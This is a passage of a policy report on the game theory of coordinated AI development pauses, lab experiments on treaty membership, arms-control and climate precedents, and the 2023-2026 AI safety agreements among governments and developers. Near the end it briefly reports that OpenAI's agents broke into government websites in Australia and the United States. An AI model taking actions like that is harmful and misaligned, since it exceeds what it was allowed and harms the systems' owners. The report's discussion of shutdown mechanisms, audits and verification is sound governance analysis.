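As news of a rival's actions gets faster, the two firms therefore become less likely to stop before they become more likely to. When news is slow, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped faces a long period of danger, so it may prefer to stop at an agreed time without proof. When news is faster, waiting is less dangerous, so each firm would rather see its rival stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Going first is worthwhile only when news is very fast, because a rational rival will then follow almost at once.

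Firms can stop with so little trust here because the danger is extreme. If the hazard is barely high enough to make them want to stop together (0.51 instead of 1) and the discount rate is 0.3 instead of 0.1, they need at least a 35 percent chance that the rival is rational, even if they see each other perfectly. Below that, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. With enough trust, though, an endless race can become very unlikely. In the original example, with a 50 percent chance that the rival is rational and an average delay of 0.5, the probability that two rational firms race forever is below 1 percent by Fudenberg and Koh's formula.

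A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make an agreement that relies on it less effective. However, the firms in this model stop development for good. If they could resume, a firm could pause for a month to see whether its rival did too.

### What public verification adds to private intelligence

A government with good spies might know that its rival is pausing. If the rival doesn't know this, it may still worry that the government suspects it of cheating and is about to race. Revealing the intelligence could expose its source, and the rival could dismiss it as a bluff anyway. Private intelligence can help a government detect cheating sooner, but it does not make the rival confident that the government will keep pausing.

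A public report reaches everyone at once, and everyone knows that it has. If a joint scientific panel announces that x is about 10, both governments can pause together, even if the panel's estimate is less accurate than their own secret ones. This works only if each government expects the other to rely on the panel. If both trust their own intelligence more, they will doubt each other again.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how rivals might come to trust the same source. It proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips to prove how their owners use them. Rival blocs could design this processor together, justifying each choice so that neither could easily hide a back door. Or each bloc could make its own processor, and a chip containing both would shut down if they disagreed. Representatives of each bloc would watch the factories, and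 an international body would test a random sample of the finished devices. If it tested one device in a thousand, it would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, and a 95 percent chance if there were 3,000.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also expects national intelligence agencies to search for violations and report them to the international body, as they do for nuclear technology. This would turn private intelligence into public information, provided the body could check the reports without exposing the agencies' sources. An unchecked false accusation could start the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

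True bad news can do the same. When one government privately discovers a minor violation, it can demand a correction while the other members carry on. If inspectors announce the violation, every member learns at the same time that the others may be about to leave. An agreement with public verification therefore needs to specify in advance which violations end it and which the violator can correct.

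## What experiments and earlier treaties show about membership

Economists have tested the membership game by paying people to play it. Each player gets money to keep or to contribute to a fund that benefits the whole group. Before deciding, players can join an agreement that commits its members to contribute. The researchers then compare the number who join with the number that theory predicts. Members cannot break their commitment, so these experiments don't test whether people would comply.

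### Joining in the laboratory

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) put people in groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. Every player received 20 points in each round. Each point contributed gave every player in the group 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in the other. Players first indicated whether they were willing to join an agreement. Those who were willing then voted on whether to start it, and a single "no" stopped it. If it started, members had to contribute all 20 points, while outsiders could contribute any amount.

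Theory predicts that players will form the smallest agreement that leaves its members better off than having no agreement, which has three members in the first version and two in the second. Most of the agreements that formed included all four players. But only 43 percent of attempts succeeded in the first version and 61 percent in the second, because players often preferred no agreement to one with a free-rider. When only three players in the first version were willing to join, they turned the agreement down 77 percent of the time, even though each would have earned 23.3 points by going ahead, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The fourth player would have earned 44.

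Barrett doubted that countries would give up a profitable agreement because another country had defected, but these players did something similar, at their own expense. A single "no" vote was enough to reject the agreement, however, so a minority of players may have been responsible. If the three voted independently, about 61 percent of their votes were in favour.

Burger and Kolstad (2009), in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, used groups of ten in which each player contributed everything or nothing, a choice that resembles a yes-or-no safety standard. Players who joined the agreement decided by majority vote whether all members would contribute. Theory predicts four members when a contributed token returns 0.3 tokens to every player, and two when it returns 0.6. On average, 3.5 and 5.1 players joined. Membership therefore rose when cooperation did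 more good, contrary to the paradox of cooperation. Some players may have joined because they were willing to contribute anyway. Even without an agreement, players contributed 41 percent of their tokens, although a selfish player would contribute none.

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, came closest to testing the baseline model, using groups of ten and payoffs of the same shape as the model's. When members had to do what was best for the members as a whole, 3.5 players joined on average, close to the predicted three. By Finus's reasoning, halving this requirement should have attracted six members, but only 3.2 joined on average and contributions fell.

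Membership rose to an average of 5.1 when members set the minimum requirement themselves. Each member learned how many had joined and then proposed a minimum, and the lowest proposal bound them all. In larger agreements, the minimum was lower relative to what would have been best for the members.

| Experiment | Players | Predicted members | Average members | Contributions without an agreement | Contributions with one |
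|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosfeld and colleagues, return of 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 5.0 of 20 | 10.6 of 20 |
| Kosfeld and colleagues, return of 0.65 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 12.4 of 20 | 14.1 of 20 |
| Burger and Kolstad, return of 0.3 | 10 | 4 | 3.5 | 41 percent (both returns) | 48 percent (both returns) |
| Burger and Kolstad, return of 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 5.1 | as above | as above |
| Dannenberg and colleagues, full requirement | 10 | 3 | 3.5 | 12.3 | 12.1 |
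| Dannenberg and colleagues, half requirement | 10 | 6 | 3.2 | 12.3 | 8.5 |
| Dannenberg and colleagues, members set the minimum | 10 | 3 | 5.1 | 12.3 | 14.8 |

The averages for the groups of four include only agreements that formed. In the last three rows, full cooperation would mean contributing 50. Only the increase in the first row is statistically clear when each group counts as one observation.

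When Dannenberg and colleagues applied the lowest-proposal rule to all ten players, who could not opt out, contributions averaged 22.1 and reached 27.5 in the last five rounds. In a later article, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), they conclude that voluntary agreements achieve less than compulsory ones because of a trade-off between participation and commitment. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) reports a similar trade-off. Changing the size of the majority that members need to set their contributions affects how many join and how much they contribute, but has no significant effect on total welfare.

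Large agreements lasted best in the groups of four. In the first version, the share of agreements that included everyone rose from 70 percent in the first five rounds to 86 percent in the last five. Membership tended to decline in the groups of ten. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where only a few powers matter and each would notice if another stayed out. But the players had less than €25 at stake on average, and free-riders gained no lasting lead over the others. A government that rejected a partial agreement because it seemed unfair might face an AI race.

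### Kyoto and Paris

Governments also object to free-riders. Kosfeld and colleagues recall that when the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not expect the protocol to succeed without the Americans.

The Kyoto Protocol set binding emission limits for industrial countries for 2008 to 2012 and none for developing countries. Canada ratified it and promised to cut emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they rose well above the 1990 level. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 percent penalty. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, about two weeks before the first period ended, so it never faced the penalty. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties but took on no targets for the second period.

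The Paris Agreement of 2015 has less depth, since each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Finke counts 194 parties, but only 57 of them had submitted their latest plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. The United States still left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Both decisions to leave followed a change of president, while the treaty's demands stayed the same. A model that treats each country as a single player with fixed preferences cannot explain this.

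The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement fit the idea that governments accept broader membership or deeper commitments, but rarely both. Comparing them doesn't isolate this trade-off, because Paris also ended Kyoto's strict division between industrial and developing countries.

When Finke's survey appeared in July 2026, no other country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Climate change does its harm slowly, and one country's extra emissions over a few years add little to total warming, so the other members can carry on and hope that the missing one returns. If the United States left an AI agreement, China would find it much harder to wait for its return.

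### Does high compliance mean success?

In 1993, the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that governments usually comply with treaties without the threat of punishment, and that they fail mostly because the terms are unclear or they lack the means to comply. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments may comply because they mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would do anyway. They argued that a treaty that requires larger changes gives governments more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

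A 2016 study by Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found that all 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period met their targets. Only nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and had to use the protocol's trading mechanisms to comply. Together, the 36 emitted less than their targets allowed, in large part because heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed before the protocol existed. The count also excludes Canada, which withdrew and would have missed its target had it stayed.

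One reply is that treaties do change behaviour, even with little punishment. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain international payments were less likely to restrict them. She attributed this largely to concern for their reputations. But Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that much of the difference came from the kind of country that chose to accept the rule.

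A shallow agreement can become deeper. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer mainly committed its parties to research, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added binding limits. This precedent is a better argument for starting with modest AI standards than a good compliance record would be, because if developers already test their models before release, their compliance with a testing rule is weak evidence that they would accept a limit on development speed.

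### Wide membership with inspections

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 190 parties and requires far more of some than of others. A country with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up little by joining, whereas Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan have since tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. Membership is therefore widest among the countries whose restraint matters least, as it would be in an AI agreement with many signatories but few frontier developers.

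The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects members' nuclear facilities. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish the violator. An Iranian opposition group, not the agency, revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. After years of sanctions, Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in 2015.

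The United States abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran later reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened. The American government objected partly to what the deal left out, including Iran's missiles, and inspections could not resolve that objection. Better verification of AI training would likewise help governments that doubt their rivals' compliance, but it would not help a government that had decided the terms were bad.

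North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in 1993, suspended the withdrawal before it took effect, and left in 2003. The treaty survived this disputed exit and North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. South Korea and Japan, the neighbours with most reason to respond in kind, stayed in, probably in part because they could rely on American protection. If the United States or China left an AI agreement, the other would have no such protector.

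The Biological Weapons Convention has almost as many parties (189), and none has withdrawn, but it has no inspections. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme for years before defectors exposed it. A government that can cheat unnoticed has little reason to leave, so stable membership of an AI agreement without verification would not by itself show that members were complying.

### Withdrawal clauses

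Treaty clauses that let a party withdraw are very common, according to the law review article *Exiting Treaties*. Finke compares these clauses in eight arms-control and environmental treaties, counting the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol as one treaty.

| Treaty | Notice required | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | two years, after a minimum term of about 14 years | Japan, which ended the treaty |
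| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | three months | North Korea, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | three months | none |
| Vienna Convention, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | one year, after the first four years | none |
| START, 1991 | six months | none |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | one year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
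| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | one year | none |

Finke lists a six-month notice period for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X of the treaty requires three months. None of the eight treaties specifies when its goal has been met and the whole treaty can end. Most of the arms-control treaties allow a party to leave only if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, though in practice the party decides for itself whether this has happened.

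Treaties that limited arms among a few rivals are the closest precedents for AI. The Washington Naval Treaty is a rare case in which one country's exit ended the agreement for everyone, but Japan still left because it wanted to build more ships than the treaty allowed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted American and Soviet missile defences for 30 years, until the United States left because it wanted protection from terrorists and smaller hostile states. A treaty between two rivals can therefore fail because of a threat from outside it. Russia halted inspections under New START in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both promised to keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could inspect the other any more, and the treaty has since expired.

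Finke's argument for requiring four months' notice of withdrawal from an AI agreement also concerns a country outside it. In this scenario, a country that was far behind acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreement's compute limit and begins building a data centre. Members need to be free to respond before it overtakes them. Four months is the fastest such a centre has been built so far, although the quickest plan for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. If construction speeds up, four months' notice could be too long. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

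Four months' notice is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010). But longer periods suit problems that develop more slowly. A one-year notice period like that of the Paris Agreement would exceed the American lead over China in AI, which Finke puts at about seven months.

A short notice period also gives the remaining members less warning. A member that planned to leave could assemble chips and staff during the four months and start training the day they ended. To guard against this, members could require a departing country to admit inspectors for some time after it leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty already has obligations that outlast membership, protecting existing investments for 20 years after a country withdraws.

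Finke also proposes that the agreement expire after five years, with a possible two-year extension, unless the members have agreed by then on conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed end date gives developers a reason to prepare for a race as it approaches. The players in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment knew when the game would end, and they too contributed less at the finish. In the first version, average contributions peaked at 15.3 points in round 18 and fell to 11 in round 20, the last.

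## Who has joined AI safety agreements, and who has not

Governments and AI developers have signed several agreements on AI safety since 2023. None is a treaty, and only the European Union's code of practice is backed by a law. The rest are declarations and pledges, which a signatory can stop following without formally leaving. The table lists the main agreements up to late November 2026 and shows who had and had not joined each one at or soon after signing.

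| Date | Agreement | Members | Notable outsiders | What it requires | Checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Russia | cooperation on understanding risks | none | none |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | a published safety framework; no model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | companies report on themselves | none |
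| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | about 60 countries, including China | US, UK | broad principles | none | none |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | about two dozen companies | Meta, Chinese developers | risk assessment, security, incident reports | EU AI Office | fines under the AI Act, which also binds non-signatories |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and organisations, including the US and China | few | broad principles, voluntary projects | none | none |
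| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 political leaders | US, China, UK | calls for testing, common standards and a possible UN institution | none | none |
| September 2026 | US-China AI dialogue | US, China | everyone else | talks and a channel for incidents | none | none |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | six American companies, with President Trump also signing | Microsoft, all foreign developers | internal controls, outside audits, a board committee | auditors hired by the companies | none |
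| November 2026 | Paris Declaration | six governments and ten companies | US, China, Google, Meta | disclosure, some outside testing, shutdown mechanisms | independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | none |

### What governments have signed

The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only ones in the table that both the United States and China signed. Neither obliges a government to do anything specific. At Bletchley Park, governments agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm and promised to study the problem together. In New Delhi, they endorsed secure and trustworthy AI and a set of voluntary projects.

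The baseline model does little to explain who joins an agreement that requires only what players would do anyway. In the ten-player example, each player makes one unit of effort on its own and gets a payoff of 9.5. If an agreement requires exactly one unit, a player gets 9.5 whether it joins or not, so an agreement of any size passes both stability tests. Signatories must have had reasons outside the model, such as wanting to be seen at a summit or to please its host.

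The Paris summit of February 2025 produced an equally general statement, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The British government objected that the statement had too little practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. In the membership models, a player stays out to avoid effort, but Britain's stated objection was closer to a complaint that the statement did too little.

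The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026. The leaders of Germany, Australia, Canada, Singapore and South Africa signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China and Britain did not, and reports conflict on whether France's leader signed. According to Hindustan Times, the signatories want developers to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want UN member states to consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. They did not propose any thresholds, and the statement is not binding.

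Few of the 22 leaders govern a country with a frontier developer, and the first demand addresses companies based mostly in other countries. The leaders' countries resemble the small states in the model with unequal players, which are easy to recruit but add little to an agreement.

### The Paris Declaration's uncertain membership

President Emmanuel Macron's declaration of 9 November 2026 was the first of these agreements that several governments signed together with developers. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the full text. Developers will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and will build mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories are to share information about serious incidents and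 publish evaluation results in a common format, leaving out anything sensitive.

The declaration's qualifications limit what its promises require. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already admits a few outside testers may have nothing to change. Every developer must have a way to shut a model down, but no clause specifies when to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes the lack of shared risk limits and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

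It is unclear exactly who signed the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI. The three governments may have signed after the Canadian list was published, since the declaration is open to new signatures, or the Dutch ministry may have included governments that only took part in the meeting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* reports that the British and Japanese prime ministers took part, and that Japan's Sanae Takaichi stressed that states could supervise models in different ways.

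The official texts differ too. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas in which the signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian version omits it. Such differences would cause trouble in an agreement with penalties, because a member could dispute what it had signed. A treaty normally has a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the authoritative text and the list of parties.

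US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. BetaKit doubts that the commitments can achieve much without the two countries that lead in AI.

### What developers have signed

The next table shows how nine developers responded to the four agreements open to companies. The White House signed up only American firms, so foreign developers' absence from its column is weak evidence about their willingness to join.

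| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU code | White House Accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Meta | yes | no | yes | no |
| xAI | yes | safety chapter only | yes | no |
| Mistral AI | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Zhipu AI | yes | no | no | no |
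| DeepSeek | no | no | no | no |

The Seoul commitments have the most demanding terms. A company that signs agrees not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep severe risks below an acceptable level. But each company sets that level itself, and no outside body decides whether a model's risks exceed it.

The EU code gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. It can use other methods to comply, but it must still obey the Act, which provides for fines of up to 3 percent of a model provider's worldwide turnover. The code's wide membership is therefore poor evidence that voluntary agreements attract members, since the underlying duties are compulsory for anyone who sells in Europe.

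Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes four layers of oversight in the White House Accord. Company controls monitor what models can do and are meant to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, outside auditors check again, and an independent board committee supervises the whole process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that the measures might later become law. The accord lets the companies choose their own auditors and sets no limit on capability or speed.

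Google and Meta agreed to outside auditors at the White House but did not sign the Paris Declaration six weeks later. The Declaration's testing promise is, if anything, weaker, so the burden of testing is unlikely to explain their absence. They may have objected to another of its promises, "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which an American company might read as accepting foreign supervision. Another possible reason is that the US government has more power over these companies than the French government does. According to Fortune (2026), export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market for several weeks in 2026. A developer that depends on the US government's goodwill has good reason to attend a signing ceremony with the president, regardless of its view of audits.

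### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had already moved in this direction in April 2025 with a Preparedness Framework that allows it to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

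A developer in a coordination game would pause only when well ahead, because pausing alone means falling behind without removing the danger. But this rule cannot produce a joint pause. If three leading developers all adopt it and are within a few weeks of one another, none has a significant lead, so all three can keep racing without breaking a promise. To pause together, they would need to pledge to pause if the others did, with some way to check that the others had.

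Anthropic remains a signatory of the Seoul commitments, though its new policy is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model whose risks it cannot contain. No one had the authority to decide whether the policy broke that promise, and Anthropic did not have to withdraw. The stability tests do not cover the possibility that a pledge like this can keep the same members while requiring less of them in practice.

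In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for anyone else to agree. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Amodei's position but did not make an equivalent promise. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

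OpenAI's response is the clearest case so far of one leading developer matching another. The two companies are similar enough in capability that each cares what the other does, and embedded evaluators could shorten the time either could race unnoticed. Still, admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. Amodei's other two steps, an industry-wide agreement on pace and cooperation among governments, depend on others, and no developer has taken them alone.

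A July 2026 letter made the condition explicit. According to Fortune, it called for ways to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold all companies to the same rules at the same time, and for international coordination in building the necessary tools. A company can support such a letter at little risk, because it promises to slow down only under arrangements that do not yet exist. But by supporting it, the company would at least show rivals that it prefers a joint slowdown to a race, which is useful information in a coordination game.

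### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

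The AI talks were part of a larger bargain. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the same summit produced a trade council and a $30 billion arrangement for reducing tariffs. This connection could help keep the talks going, because a government that abandoned them might put the trade deal at risk. But a quarrel over tariffs could also end the talks, even if both governments still wanted them.

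An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a race, and it requires no restraint. Officials who speak directly avoid the email game's problem of lost messages, although they may still doubt what they hear.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. The two governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel. They had scheduled another round of the dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

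The main result was an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The new understanding covers much more, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

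Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States is therefore discussing AI risks with China while trying to stay ahead of it. Under the size rule, chip controls could put even a modest joint standard out of reach if they widened that lead enough. The United States could also offer to ease the controls in exchange for Chinese restraint, but it has not done so.

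### Pax Silica protects chips, not safety

The US government stayed out of the Paris Declaration while recruiting members for its own agreement, Pax Silica. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things that AI depends on. A News reports that a few days before the APEC summit, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories will cooperate to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure and to reduce their dependence on risky suppliers, but the agreement contains no safety standard for AI models.

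Pax Silica's founding declaration has a wider membership. The Daily Jagran's *India Joins US-Led Global Push To Protect AI Supply Chains* reports 24 signatories. Ten of them, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined at the 2026 summit. Governments that want a secure place in the chip supply chain have a reason to join, because members can favour one another over outsiders.

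The United States thus leads a club, Pax Silica, that could exclude outsiders from something valuable but has no safety standard. The Paris signatories have the beginnings of a standard, but they have nothing to withhold from countries that ignore it. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, belongs to both groups. If Pax Silica's members made access to chips conditional on safety rules, they would have much of the leverage that Scher and colleagues want for their proposed treaty. For now, the club's purpose is closer to helping its members win a race, and China has good reason to see it that way.

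### How well the four views fit

The record is weak evidence for the free-riding view, which holds that agreements attract many members only if they require little. New Delhi attracted 88 signatories with almost no obligations, while the Paris Declaration began with six governments and slightly more obligations. This fits the view, but the difference in obligations is small, and New Delhi was a large summit at which governments had a text ready to endorse, whereas the Paris Declaration came from a single meeting of about 50 people. The White House Accord has more detailed duties than either and attracted most of the leading American developers, though only six companies from one country.

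The absence of the leading powers is harder to explain with the size rule, under which the largest player joins every agreement. The United States is the largest player in AI by most measures, yet it has signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration. The calculation in which a leader expects to win the race explains this better, since such a leader joins only if others compensate it. So does the rule for players with different stakes, if the American government thinks the danger is small. Trump told the APEC summit that AI was "almost completely good", but also that "we have to be careful". Concessions might bring in a government that expects to win, while one that sees little danger would first need better evidence of the danger.

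Nobody has yet seriously tested the second view. The US-China dialogue would end if either government left, but it requires only talks. No other agreement in the table needs particular members to take effect or to continue. When the United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025, the others went ahead, as Barrett would expect, but they gave up nothing by doing so. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development would be a much better test, because either country would lose the other's restraint if it left.

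Pax Silica has grown, as the third view would predict. The EU code is more ambiguous, because signing it makes compliance simpler but the fines apply whether or not a company signs. A true test would need a safety standard that outsiders would lose chips, customers or technology for ignoring.

The timing gives some support to the shared-danger view. The Call for Control, the US-China announcement, the White House Accord and the Paris Declaration all came within seven weeks, after OpenAI's agents had broken into government websites in Australia and the United States and other developers had reported similar incidents. Scholefield and colleagues had suspected that governments would act only once AI had done some harm. OpenAI also matched Anthropic, which looks like coordination between near-equals. Yet all these players agreed to watch, report and talk, and none agreed to slow down. If fear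 of disaster makes restraint self-interested, it is unclear why that fear has so far produced so little restraint. Perhaps the players still think the danger is moderate, or perhaps each expects the others to race.

### Why signatures prove little so far

Four of the nine agreements in the table were less than three months old in late November 2026. No government or company seems to have formally withdrawn from any of the nine, but this is weak evidence that they are stable. A member that loses interest can simply ignore an agreement, and most of these agreements have never required enough of members to make them want to leave.

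Signatories may also promise only what they were going to do anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before they promised in Seoul to publish one. Signing improved their reputations without requiring anything extra of them, so their later compliance doesn't show whether the agreement influenced them. Downs and colleagues made the same objection to good compliance records in general.

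Other signatories of the Seoul commitments provide somewhat better evidence. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had no such framework when they signed, and all three published one at the deadline in February 2025. The commitments probably influenced at least the timing. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found published policies from only 12 of the 20 signatories, and the other eight faced no penalty. Even the companies that met the deadline only had to write a document. Showing that the commitments can restrain a developer would require a case in which a company held back a profitable model because of them while a rival went ahead with its own.
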